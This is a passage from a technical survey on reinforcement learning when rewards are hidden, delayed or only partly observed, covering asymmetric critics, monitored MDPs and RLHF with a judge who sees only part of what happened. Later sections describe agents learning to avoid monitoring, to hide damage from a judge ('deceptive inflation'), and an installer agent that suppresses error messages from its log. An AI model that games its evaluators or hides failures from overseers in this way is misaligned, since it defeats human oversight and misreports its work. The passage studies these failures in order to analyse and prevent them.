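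A critic that reads the whole history usually needs its own memory network. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove that the critic can instead use the policy's memory together with the state. The memory determines the probabilities of the next action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and observation, and the observation updates the memory. The future therefore depends on the history only through the state and the memory. The memory alone would not be enough, because the same memory can occur with different hidden states.

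In tests, a simulated drone had to catch another drone using a camera. The new critic reached the same final return as a critic with its own memory network and learned faster. It was only marginally better than the state-only critic, and only in an arena where a wall could hide the target. The state-only critic's bias can therefore be small in practice, at least when the agent does not have to take extra actions to gather information.

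### Where the benefit comes from

Baisero and Amato conjecture that the true state helps only because it is a useful summary of the history, which would mean that any state drawn at random from the agent's belief would do as well. That is plausible if the critic's estimate replaces the return completely, but it fails when the algorithm subtracts a prediction from the actual return. In the courier example, showing the critic the real parcel type lowers the mean square of the advantage from 54 to 29, while showing it a randomly drawn type would raise it to 79.

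Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, explain the reduction with the law of total variance. Knowing an extra signal $i$ can only lower the average variance of the return, or leave it as it was:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid h,i)\,\big|\,h\big]\le\operatorname{Var}(G\mid h).$$

For the courier, the return has a variance of 54. The informed predictions lie 5 above or 5 below their average, which accounts for 25 of that variance and leaves 29. Ebi and colleagues also prove that the critic's extra signal need not be the full state. If the critic also has the history, any signal that depends on the current state leaves the policy update correct on average.

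A designer then has to choose among many possible signals. Ebi and colleagues propose a test that needs no trained policy. It removes the parts of the return and the signal that the history and action already predict, then checks whether the remainders are related. The contents of the courier's parcel would pass this test, but the colour of the van would not. A second test trains critics with and without the signal and compares their prediction errors.

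In one artificial task, the agent saw two of five features, and the reward depended mostly on two of the hidden ones. Test returns summed over training were about 106,000 when the critic got no extra information, 119,000 when it saw all five features, and 123,000 when it saw all but the irrelevant hidden feature. The standard deviation across ten runs was about 18,000, so the gap between the last two totals is weak evidence that leaving out the irrelevant feature helped. Irrelevant information can do more harm in other tasks, such as a card-matching task with a large state, where a critic given the full state struggled to learn.

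Besides reducing noise, letting the critic see the state can remove error caused by aliasing, which occurs when the agent's memory doesn't distinguish histories that imply different things about the state. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares upper bounds on the error of two critics, one that sees only the agent's memory and one that also sees the state. Both bounds contain terms for limited data and for the limited range of functions the critic can represent. The bound for the critic that sees only the memory has an additional term for aliasing. This term depends on the distance between what the complete history implies about the state and what the agent's memory implies, summed over future steps and multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$. More training data does not reduce it. Letting the critic see the state removes this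 term from the bound on the critic's error, and a similar one from the bound on the policy's performance.

A courier that reads a parcel's label and then forgets it shows what the aliasing term measures. The courier's complete history shows which kind of parcel it has, but given only its memory at the door, the two kinds are equally likely. If it chooses its handovers at random, a blind critic makes the same mistake at pick-up as Q-learning did, and values accepting a fragile parcel above declining it. The informed critic predicts −3 at the door and correctly favours declining. If the parcels never had labels, the aliasing term is zero, because the complete history contains nothing that the memory lacks. The informed critic then helps only by lowering variance, an effect that Lambrechts and colleagues do not study.

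The analysis covers only critics that compute a weighted sum of fixed features and agents with a fixed rule for updating their memory. A smaller upper bound also does not prove that the actual error is smaller. Another term in the bound can grow, because the algorithm has to fit a policy update to advantages that vary with a state the policy cannot see. For the courier, the same fast handover has an advantage of +3 or −7, depending on that state.

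The practical effect can be large. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) trained controllers for a craft whose thrusters can fail. In one setting, a controller with no memory and no information about the faults succeeded in 4.8% of cases when its critic could not see the faults either, and in 66.4% when the critic could. Adding a memory to the controller raised the success rate only to about 70%. The memoryless controller could not identify the faults, so it must have learned to steer in a way that copes with many of them. The controller trained with the blind critic could have represented the same policy, but its training did not find it.

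### Critics that see the outcome

Training logs also contain information that arrived after the agent acted, some of which describes the moment of the decision. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (López and Cruz, 2026) studies robots whose observations arrive several steps late. By the end of an episode, the log contains the true state at every step, so the critic can use it while the policy still acts on old observations. Giving the critic this extra input improved the average score over delays from 0 to 16 steps on six of eight control tasks, compared with the same algorithm without it. The improvement was large on some tasks and tiny on others, and at 16 steps the method also struggled.

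Part of the reason may be that their critic gets only the policy's current input and the present state. With a delay of four steps, the policy's next three inputs are the states between those two. The critic doesn't get these states, so it lacks some of the information that determines the policy's next actions.

Other late information is a consequence of the action, and giving it to the critic can push the update in the wrong direction. Suppose the courier's critic sees the damage report. A broken parcel always means a reward of −10, so the critic predicts −10, the advantage is 0, and the update doesn't penalize the handover that broke the parcel. For intact parcels, the critic predicts 6, the average of one fast handover worth 10 and two careful ones worth 4 each. A fast handover of a sturdy parcel then has an advantage of +4, and every careful handover has −2. The average advantage is +2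 for fast and −2 for careful, the reverse of the correct values, so the robot learns to hand parcels over fast and breaks the fragile ones.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that prevents this. Let $\Phi$ now stand for the hindsight information given to the critic, not a potential. The update stays correct on average if $\Phi$ reveals nothing about the action beyond what the history already does:

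$$\Pr(a\mid h,\Phi)=\pi(a\mid h).$$

The baseline then cancels for the same reason that a baseline depending on the hidden state does. They also prove that using $\Phi$ never increases the mean square of the advantage. A next-day inspection that identifies what was in the box meets the condition, since the handover cannot change what the depot put in. The damage report fails the condition because a broken parcel shows that the handover was fast.

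If the condition fails, multiplying the baseline by $\pi(a\mid h)/\Pr(a\mid h,\Phi)$ restores the correct average. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) uses this correction with the return as the hindsight information. The contribution coefficients described earlier use the same two probabilities to assign credit for an outcome. The correction can add noise, and it requires that every action the policy might have taken is still possible given $\Phi$. A damage report rules out a careful handover, so the correction does not work there.

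The depot can still use the damage reports. After a fast handover, the report shows whether the parcel was sturdy or fragile. After a careful one, the depot can toss a coin and write down "sturdy" or "fragile". The depot then records "fragile" half the time after either handover, so the record meets the condition. A critic that uses this record again predicts 7 or −3, and the mean square of the advantage is again 29. The invented entries do no harm because a careful handover earns 4 for either parcel. This is a simple case of a method described by Mesnard and colleagues, which draws one guess about the hidden circumstances from their probabilities given everything in the log. The method needs an accurate model of how those circumstances and the action produce the outcome.

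Their main method, counterfactual credit assignment, learns $\Phi$ without such a model. One network computes $\Phi$ from the complete episode, and the critic predicts the return from the history and $\Phi$. A third network predicts the action from the same inputs. The first network is trained to make the return predictable, with a penalty if the third network predicts the action better than the policy's own action probabilities do. $\Phi$ should then capture only luck that the action did not influence.

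They tested this on a task where the agent was rewarded for matching a number, with random noise in the reward. Feedback after each choice mixed the noise with the number and the action. More noise badly hurt ordinary training but hardly affected the new method. With very little noise, the new method did worse than ordinary training, because $\Phi$ still contained traces of the action and the critic attributed part of the agent's success to chance. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

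Another test used a version of the earlier task with a key, apples and a door. Opening the door earned 1 point. All ten apples were worth 1 point each in some episodes and 10 each in others, so the total score revealed little about the key. Ordinary actor-critic training needed about 3 billion steps before the agent opened the door 80% of the time, and the new method reached that rate much sooner. When every apple was always worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

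## Learning when the reward is shown rarely or never

In all the training described so far, the agent eventually received a reward for every episode, even if the reward came late or covered many actions. Now suppose the depot learns about damage only when it pays an inspector to visit the customer. Breakage still counts as −10 when nobody checks the parcel. The robot should therefore maximise the total reward of all its deliveries, although it can learn from only a few of them.

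### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, studies the simplest version of this problem. At each step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to take a fixed penalty $c$ to see the reward. The agent collects the reward either way. One of the paper's examples is a clinical trial, where the reward is a patient's health and measuring it takes an expensive test.

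They begin with an agent that faces the same choice in each of $n$ rounds. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always picking the best action, plus the points deducted for looking at rewards. Without the deduction, the worst-case regret of a good algorithm grows like $n^{1/2}$. With it, regret grows like $n^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 10,000 points instead of 1,000.

A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose the best two actions differ by $\Delta$ on average. Telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. If looking is free, each trial of the worse action loses only $\Delta$, so the test costs about $1/\Delta$. If each look costs $c$, the test costs about $c/\Delta^2$. An agent that skips the test can lose $n\Delta$. The worst gap is the one at which testing and not testing cost the same:

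$$n\Delta=\frac1\Delta\;\Rightarrow\; n\Delta=n^{1/2},\qquad\qquad n\Delta=\frac{c}{\Delta^2}\;\Rightarrow\; n\Delta=c^{1/3}n^{2/3}.$$

The best strategy is to look at the reward for a while, despite the penalty for looking, and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't look in one round, it knows no more in the next and has fewer rounds left to use anything it might learn.

Deciding when to stop observing rewards is hard. Observing the reward for an action always earns $c$ less than taking the same action without observing it, so an agent that simply picks the most promising option never observes. Considering only the value of the next observation doesn't work either. Suppose the courier knows that a careful handover earns 4 and has inspected ten fast ones, six of which broke the parcel, for an average of −2. One more intact parcel would raise the average only to −0.9, so the courier would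 still prefer careful handovers and the next inspection seems worthless. But ten intact parcels in a row would raise it to 4, the same as a careful handover.

Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many inspections in a row could change which action the agent prefers, and compare the total points deducted for them with the loss the agent expects from settling on its current preference. If each inspection deducts 1 point, ten inspections deduct 10. If 1,000 deliveries remain and there is a 1% chance that fast handovers are 2 points better per delivery, settling now loses 20 points on average, so the inspections are worthwhile. In tests with deductions of 2 and 50 per inspection, this rule never quite came first, but it coped better than its rivals with changes in the deduction.

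When actions also lead to new states, some rewards are not worth observing, however small the penalty for observing them. Every game of chess visits the opening position exactly once, so its reward cannot affect which policy is best. One test used a corridor that forks at the end, where only the rewards of the two last states are worth observing. Rules that estimated the value of information for each state did well there. On a chain of ten states, they observed rewards too often, and never observing them did remarkably well when the penalty was large. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these small tests as a rigorous comparison. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) later related the problem to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, where the state includes what the agent has learned so far.

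### An environment and a monitor

Being able to see the reward immediately for a fixed penalty is a narrow case. A household robot might get feedback only when its owner is home or when it works in a room with a sensor, and the sensor might fail. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such cases as two linked processes. The environment has states $s^e$, actions $a^e$ and rewards $r^e$, as in an ordinary MDP. The monitor has its own states $s^m$, actions $a^m$ and rewards $r^m$, such as a penalty for using a sensor. The robot's actions in the environment can change the monitor's state, for example when it enters a room with a camera.

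The agent sees both states, but in place of the true reward it receives

$$\hat r_t\sim M(r^e_t,s^m_t,a^m_t),$$

which is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "no reward shown". Its objective still contains the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(r^e_t+r^m_t)\Big].$$

If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it loses the same amount of reward as if the owner had been watching. A delayed reward based on the owner's reaction on coming home might miss the spill, because the water could have dried by then, and the robot would then learn that spilling water in an empty house carries no penalty.

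Whether an agent can solve such a problem depends on what it can learn from its observations. Parisi and colleagues call two problems indistinguishable if every policy would produce the same observations with the same probabilities in both. A problem is solvable if a single policy is optimal in all the problems indistinguishable from it. The agent need not see every reward for this to hold. For example, a hidden reward for the opening position of a game would not change which policy is optimal. A problem is hopeless if the monitor always returns $\bot$.

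### Why a missing reward is not a zero

Many learning programs need a number at every step, but filling in zero when the reward isn't shown can make a bad plan look good. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places in a row, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and moving back gives +2. Between B and C, one direction gives −1 and the other gives +1. The agent sees the reward for a move only if it asks to be monitored, which it can do without penalty. Its best plan is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip. If it counts a missing reward as 0, it can move to A unmonitored, ask for monitoring on the way back, and record +2 for a round trip whose true total is −8. The depot in the earlier example made a similar mistake when it counted every parcel without a complaint as intact.

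They compared five ways of handling $\bot$ on a grid of 3 by 3 squares, where the goal paid 1 and monitoring cost 0.2 per step. In the first task the agent could ask for monitoring at any step. The second added squares with a reward of −10. In the third, a button in one corner turned the monitor on and off. Within 10,000 steps, each method settled on the same kind of policy in all 100 runs:

| Treatment of a missing reward | Ask for monitoring | Ask, with penalty squares | Button, with penalty squares |
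|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | not optimal | not optimal | not optimal |
| Skip the update | not optimal | not optimal | not optimal |
| Separate estimates for $r^e$ and $r^m$, maximise the sum | optimal | optimal | not optimal |
| Separate estimates, maximise $r^e$ first | optimal | optimal | not optimal |
| Fill in a learned estimate of $r^e$ | optimal | optimal | optimal |

The agent that counted $\bot$ as 0 gave up reward for monitoring when it was about to reach the goal and crossed the penalty squares unmonitored. Such an agent has a reason to avoid being monitored, which is a mild form of the tampering discussed later. If an agent instead skips the update when the reward is $\bot$, its estimates for unmonitored steps never change from their starting values. The agent that did this asked for monitoring at every step, and in the button task it moved at random whenever the monitor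 was off.

Separate estimates for $r^e$ and $r^m$ failed in the button task. When the monitor was on, the estimate for $r^e$ favoured the safe route, while the estimate for $r^m$ favoured crossing the penalty squares to end the negative $r^m$ quickly. Their sum favoured neither route, and in one corner the agent walked into the wall. The agent that put $r^e$ first reached the goal safely but never took the detour to switch the monitor off.

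The successful method keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average whenever the reward is missing. Because the average doesn't depend on the monitor, a penalty the agent has seen once while monitored still counts when the agent is unmonitored. The method doesn't change the objective, and its main drawback is slower learning. When rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw the true reward learned up to twice as fast as one using this method.

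Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy in a finite problem under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any combined state to any other, every environment reward must be visible in at least some circumstances, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing.

The proof also needs an unstated condition, that whether the monitor shows a reward doesn't depend on the reward's value. Suppose only satisfied customers fill in the courier's survey. For an unlabelled parcel, a fast handover then produces either +10 or no answer. The monitor is truthful and the reward is often visible, but the running average is 10 instead of 0, and the courier learns to hand everything over fast. More surveys would not help, because the agent would see the same data whether the silent customers' rewards were −1 or −10. In the grid tests,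 whether a reward was shown did not depend on its value, so the problem did not arise.

### Finding the rewards that can be seen

The guarantee assumes that the agent keeps trying everything, which ordinary exploration methods may not do. Many of them are optimistic, meaning that the agent assumes anything untried is excellent, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is disappointing. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor in which this fails. A small coin lies at the left end, next to the agent's start, and a large coin lies at the far right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which loses it points. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be excellent, so it skips the button and takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, so it never corrects its estimate and keeps taking the small coin forever.

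Their alternative separates exploring from earning reward. At each step $t$, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often, say $N$ times. If $(\log t)/N$ is above a threshold, the agent takes the quickest route it knows to that combination, regardless of the reward it expects. Otherwise it follows its best current policy. Since $\log t$ grows very slowly, exploration takes up a shrinking share of the time, but it never stops, so the agent eventually presses the button.

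An agent cannot learn the value of a reward it can never see, however much it explores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) adopts a worst-case rule for such rewards, under which the agent should choose the policy that would be best if they were all as low as possible. In the paper's illustration, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent never learns what the third path brought, so it assumes a snake and takes the path to the gold.

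This rule changes the objective wherever a reward is hidden. A courier that never sees the reward for a fast handover would assume it is −10 and always be careful. That happens to be its best policy for a mixture of unlabelled parcels, but it would lose 6 points per delivery if all the parcels were sturdy.

An agent that assumes the worst too early will never look. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore run two kinds of episode. In one, the agent earns what it can, with optimistic bonuses for rewards it has seen only a few times and the worst case for those it has never seen. In the other, it ignores the task and tries to uncover rewards for the first time. After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward, it estimates that the chance of seeing it could still be as high as

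$$1-e^{-\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sure it wants to be. With $\beta=3$, the figure is 95% after one failure, about 10% after 30 and 1% after 300, so the agent gradually gives up. In practice the exploratory episodes also become rarer over time.

They prove that, with high probability, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case policy at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, that number is proportional to

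$$\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ count the combined states and actions, $H$ is the longest episode and $\rho$ is the smallest chance, above zero, of seeing a reward. A reward that shows itself half as often doubles the bound. In a simpler problem without states, they show that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence on $\rho$.

The algorithm beat the earlier exploration method on 43 of 48 small benchmarks and matched it on the other five. In another test, the agent had to pass a bottleneck with squares whose reward of −10 it could never see. The monitor showed other rewards only 5% of the time, even when it was on. The new agent learned to avoid those squares and reach the goal, while the old one kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random first guess about their value. An agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked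 needed about 30% fewer steps.

Part of this advantage comes from the starting guess. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the old method also converges to the worst-case policy if its first guesses are pessimistic. The hidden squares were also as bad as assumed under the rule, so the test could not measure how much reward a cautious agent misses when a hidden reward is good. Because the algorithm counts visits to each state, it suits only problems with few states.

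### Guessing rewards in places nobody monitors

A neural network can estimate the reward in states that the agent has never visited, because it treats similar states similarly. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, and lost 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The grid has more than $10^{21}$ possible states, too many to list in a table. One network learned the rewards from the steps where the reward was shown, and a second network used those predictions to learn what to do.

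When the robot could ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2, it came close to the best possible return with this arrangement and soon stopped asking. With a network that counted missing rewards as 0, it asked all the time, and with one that skipped them, it asked whenever it watered. The earlier errors therefore persist in large networks.

In the next test, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the formal definition, because no observation could rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still watered both halves about equally well. The reward network's average squared error was 1.004 times as large in unmonitored situations as in monitored ones, the ratio Mohammedalamen and Bowling use to measure generalisation.

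Then they put four cacti in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, which the robot never sees. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although cacti looked different in its input. The researchers call this overgeneralisation. The ratio rose above two billion, mainly because the error in the monitored half was almost zero. This exaggerates the mistake, since predicting +1 where the true reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4. A developer who checked the network only against visible rewards would have found its predictions nearly perfect.

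The remedy is to make the agent cautious where reward networks disagree. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 of these networks from different random starting points on the same monitored data. While training the policy, the algorithm repeatedly draws ten networks, finds the $k$ that score the current policy lowest, and improves the policy against their average. A smaller $k$ makes the algorithm more cautious, while $k=10$ would average all ten networks.

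They tested this in a garden where the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the other half also contained plants of unfamiliar kinds. The robot's input describes each kind by three numbers, 1,1,0 for an ordinary plant and 0,1,1 for a cactus. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs, and how the cautious policies changed it:

| Kind of plant | Ordinary reward model | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
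|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | ×1.30 | ×1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | ×1.17 | ×1.16 |
| Unfamiliar (1,0,0) | 4.01 | ×0.20 | ×0.19 |
| Unfamiliar (1,1,1) | 0.10 | ×0.56 | ×0.41 |
| Unfamiliar (0,1,0) | 0.01 | ×0.27 | ×0.25 |

No policy watered the remaining two kinds. The kind coded 1,0,0 is the exact opposite of a cactus, which may be why the ordinary model watered it so much, though the average is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Caution cut the watering of this kind by about four fifths, while the robot watered ordinary plants more than before. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute that increase to the ensemble, which is often more accurate than a single network. Using the worst one instead of the worst five made little further difference.

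The cautious robot has not learned the correct reward for unfamiliar plants, so it would let them dry out even if they needed water. The method also depends on the networks disagreeing. If all 500 made the same wrong guess about a new plant, the most pessimistic guess would be just as wrong as the rest.

### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

The half-room robot succeeded because its network gave a plant on the right the same value as a plant on the left, an assumption no experiment could have confirmed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* examines the limits of what an agent can learn from experience, starting with the earlier toy problem in which two states look identical.

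As explained earlier, replacing the hidden reward in this problem with the effective reward leaves every policy's expected return unchanged but reduces the regret to zero. Researchers usually take "the agent learns" to mean that the average regret per step shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the original toy problem, this average approaches ½ for every algorithm, but after the replacement it is zero for every algorithm, including one that acts at random. Using the effective reward in a proof would therefore lead to the conclusion that the agent learns, even though learning is impossible in this problem.

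Learning fails here because the reward depends on a difference that has no observable consequences. An agent can learn a reward from experience only if the results of some experiment depend on it. Otherwise, a designer has to assume something, such as that the worst case holds or that two halves of a room are similar.

### Defining rewards by experiments

The essay solves this by allowing only rewards that stay within the boundary. It describes a state entirely by what the agent would observe under every possible course of action, and calls this description an instrumental state. Two states that no experiment could tell apart are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. The two identical-looking states of the toy problem therefore count as one instrumental state.

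An instrumental reward function $R$ assigns a number to each instrumental state and must satisfy two conditions. The first concerns mixtures. For any two instrumental states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any probability $p$,

$$R(p\mu+(1-p)\nu)=p\,R(\mu)+(1-p)\,R(\nu).$$

For example, suppose a box behaves like a red box with probability ½ and like a green box otherwise. No experiment can distinguish this from a coin toss that decided in advance which box the agent got, so the mixed box's reward must be the average of the red and green boxes' rewards. The second condition, continuity, requires two states to have close rewards if they would produce nearly the same observations until the distant future.

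The central theorem connects this definition to measurement. If an experiment is certain to end, and a bounded rule scores what the agent saw during it, then the average score is an instrumental reward function of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, for every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, some experiment with scores between −2 and 2 has an average score exactly equal to the reward.

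The converse is surprising because the reward may depend on what several different actions would reveal, and the agent can take only one of them. Suppose a box has two levers, and its value is the average of the probability that the left lever rings a bell and the probability that the right lever does. Pulling one lever may change what the other would do, so the agent may be unable to test both. It can instead choose a lever by tossing a fair coin, pull it, and score 1 if the bell rings and 0 otherwise. Its expected score equals the box's value.

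The proof repeats this trick at every step, with the agent choosing each action with a probability that reflects how much the reward depends on that action. This handles rewards that depend on a fixed number of future observations. By continuity, any other instrumental reward is the limit of a sequence of such rewards, each correcting the one before by a smaller amount. The agent picks one correction at random, runs its experiment and scales up the score to compensate for running only one.

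One run gives only a noisy estimate, and taking the measurement may spoil what is being measured. The essay illustrates the second problem with an agent that is rewarded for paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside control machinery that bends scrap metal, and the sounds give the agent some idea of what is happening. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the work. The agent can learn which lever movements produce paperclips by opening the shutter occasionally. To produce and keep paperclips, it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time, so it doesn't see most of the reward it earns.

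The essay calls a reward semi-instrumental if it depends on both the observable history and the current instrumental state. The agent can still estimate such a reward by experiment, but only while it remembers the history. This class is so broad that every policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward.

### How much the experiments cost

For agents that see the state but not what it is worth, like the robot that must find out whether gold or silver is heavier, the essay proves a limit on regret. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most a constant times

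$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\text{est}})(D_1+1)(D_2+1)\,(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest average time an experiment needs to estimate a state's reward. $\tau$ is the most reward the agent can lose in the long run by starting in a bad state instead of a good one, and it must be finite, which rules out irreversible mistakes. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are two measures of how varied the possible reward functions are.

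Querying a reward for a fixed penalty is a special case in which the experiment takes one step. The cube root matches the rate for such queries, where a regret of $n^{2/3}$ over $n$ rounds is $n^{-1/3}$ per round, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ corresponds to $n$. When the agent sees its rewards, the bound has a square root instead. Ignoring the logarithm, looking a thousand times further ahead shrinks the bound by a factor of about 32 if the agent sees its rewards and 10 if it has to experiment.

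The formula omits the regret from learning where actions lead, because that part shrinks faster than the rest. According to the essay, it may still dominate in practice, since a realistic environment can have an enormous number of states.

### Outcomes after the agent's own end

This theory does not cover the bodyguard robot described earlier, because all the futures in which the robot is gone are one instrumental state with one reward. The robot's destruction is also irreversible, which the regret bound excludes.

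The essay considers several solutions. The agent could model itself as a ghost that keeps receiving observations after it is destroyed but can no longer act. It would then observe a difference between futures with and without a living client, but the essay calls this construction fragile. A designer could instead allow many end states that produce the same blank observation but have different rewards. The robot could then choose the policy that is best on average given its initial beliefs, so it might well sacrifice itself. But those beliefs may be wrong, and computing the policy is intractable.

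The last proposal adds an outside advisor who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable. The reward after the robot's end could then be arbitrary, as long as the reward during its life is instrumental and the robot has a safe way to estimate it. The essay describes a regret bound as plausible under these assumptions but does not prove one.

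## When the human judge cannot see the outcome

A person who scores an agent sometimes sees only part of what the agent did, even though the agent has access to its own actions. This differs from most of the problems so far, in which somebody computed the reward correctly but the agent could not observe it.

Suppose the depot hires a judge to score the courier's deliveries on the same day. The parcels have no labels. The judge sees how long each handover took and the outside of the box, where a broken parcel leaves a dent. Before a fast handover, the courier can put tape wherever a dent would show. Using the tape subtracts 1 point, which the judge doesn't notice.

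| Policy | True average | Average as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 4 | 4 |
| Always fast, no tape | 0 | 0 |
| Always fast, with tape | −1 | 10 |

A courier that learns from the judge's scores will tape every box and hand it over fast, which is the worst of the three policies.

### What the judge's choices reveal

Lang and colleagues analyse this situation for RLHF, where the policy trains on a reward model learned from such judgments. A judge compares two trajectories at a time but sees only the observations $O(\tau)$ that a trajectory $\tau$ produces. From these, the judge forms a belief $B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))$ about which trajectory $\tau'$ actually took place. The return as it looks to the judge is the average over that belief:

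$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau').$$

The judge prefers the trajectory that looks better, with some noise:

$$\Pr(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_1)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_2)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more consistent judge. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in $G_{\text{obs}}$. With enough comparisons, the algorithm can therefore work out $G_{\text{obs}}$ for every trajectory, up to a constant. Standard RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything, so it treats $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the true return. The policy then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, its average $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of $J$, its average true return.

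The two averages agree if the judge knows exactly which policy produced the trajectories and reasons perfectly about it. A judge who knew that the courier tapes every box would think a clean box had an even chance of holding a broken parcel, and would score it −1. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the policy also keeps changing during training.

More careful scoring does not always help either. Suppose action C usually produces the best result available but occasionally goes wrong and produces the same result as action A. Action B's result looks identical to C's usual result, while A's looks different. If the judge prefers the appearance of B's result, the agent does best with B, which produces that appearance every time. If the judge prefers the appearance of A's result, the agent chooses A. No way of scoring what the judge sees makes C the only best choice.

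### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the judge's mistakes with an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(\tau)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G(\tau)),\qquad E^-(\tau)=\max(0,\,G(\tau)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)).$$

Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be their averages under policy $\pi$. Compared with a reference policy, normally the one with the highest true return, a policy shows

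- deceptive inflation if the judge overestimates it more and it looks better, so both $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher;
- overjustification if the judge underestimates it less and it is truly worse, so both $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are lower.

Emmons, who worked on the paper, uses his childhood chores to illustrate both in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see him cleaning.

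The main theorem compares a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that looks best to the judge with a policy $\pi^*$ that is truly best. If the state fully determines what the judge observes, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is not truly best, and $\pi^*$ does not look best to the judge, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof starts from the fact that the two errors account for the whole gap between appearance and truth, so $\bar E^+-\bar E^-=J_{\text{obs}}-J$ for every policy. Subtracting this equation for $\pi^*$ from the one for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ gives

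$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]=\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}})-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big].$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, so at least one on the left must be too. If the first is positive, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, it shows overjustification. The same argument works for any reference policy that is truly better than the learned one but looks worse. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a variant of RLHF that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

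When the courier tapes its boxes, the judge overestimates the reward for a sturdy parcel by 1 point, the penalty for using tape, and for a broken one by 21. The average overestimate is 11, compared with 0 for the careful policy. The taped deliveries also look better to the judge, scoring 10 compared with 4 for the careful policy, so this is deceptive inflation. It isn't overjustification, because the judge never underestimates either policy.

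Neither definition mentions intention. Emmons says this was deliberate, so an agent that finds by trial and error that tape improves its scores counts as deceptive even if it has no idea what the judge believes. The definitions depend on the reference policy. Filan points out that if the truly best policy happens to tell the judge a great deal, an agent that says less may count as deceptive. He also suggests that overjustification could be useful to somebody who is worried about what the agent is doing and wants to design a better one. The theorem counts how much providing the extra information hurts performance on the current task but gives the information no value for later tasks.

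### An installer that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues' main example is a software agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The human judge reads only the log. Installing the drivers adds 1 point and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the error message by adding a short instruction to the command.

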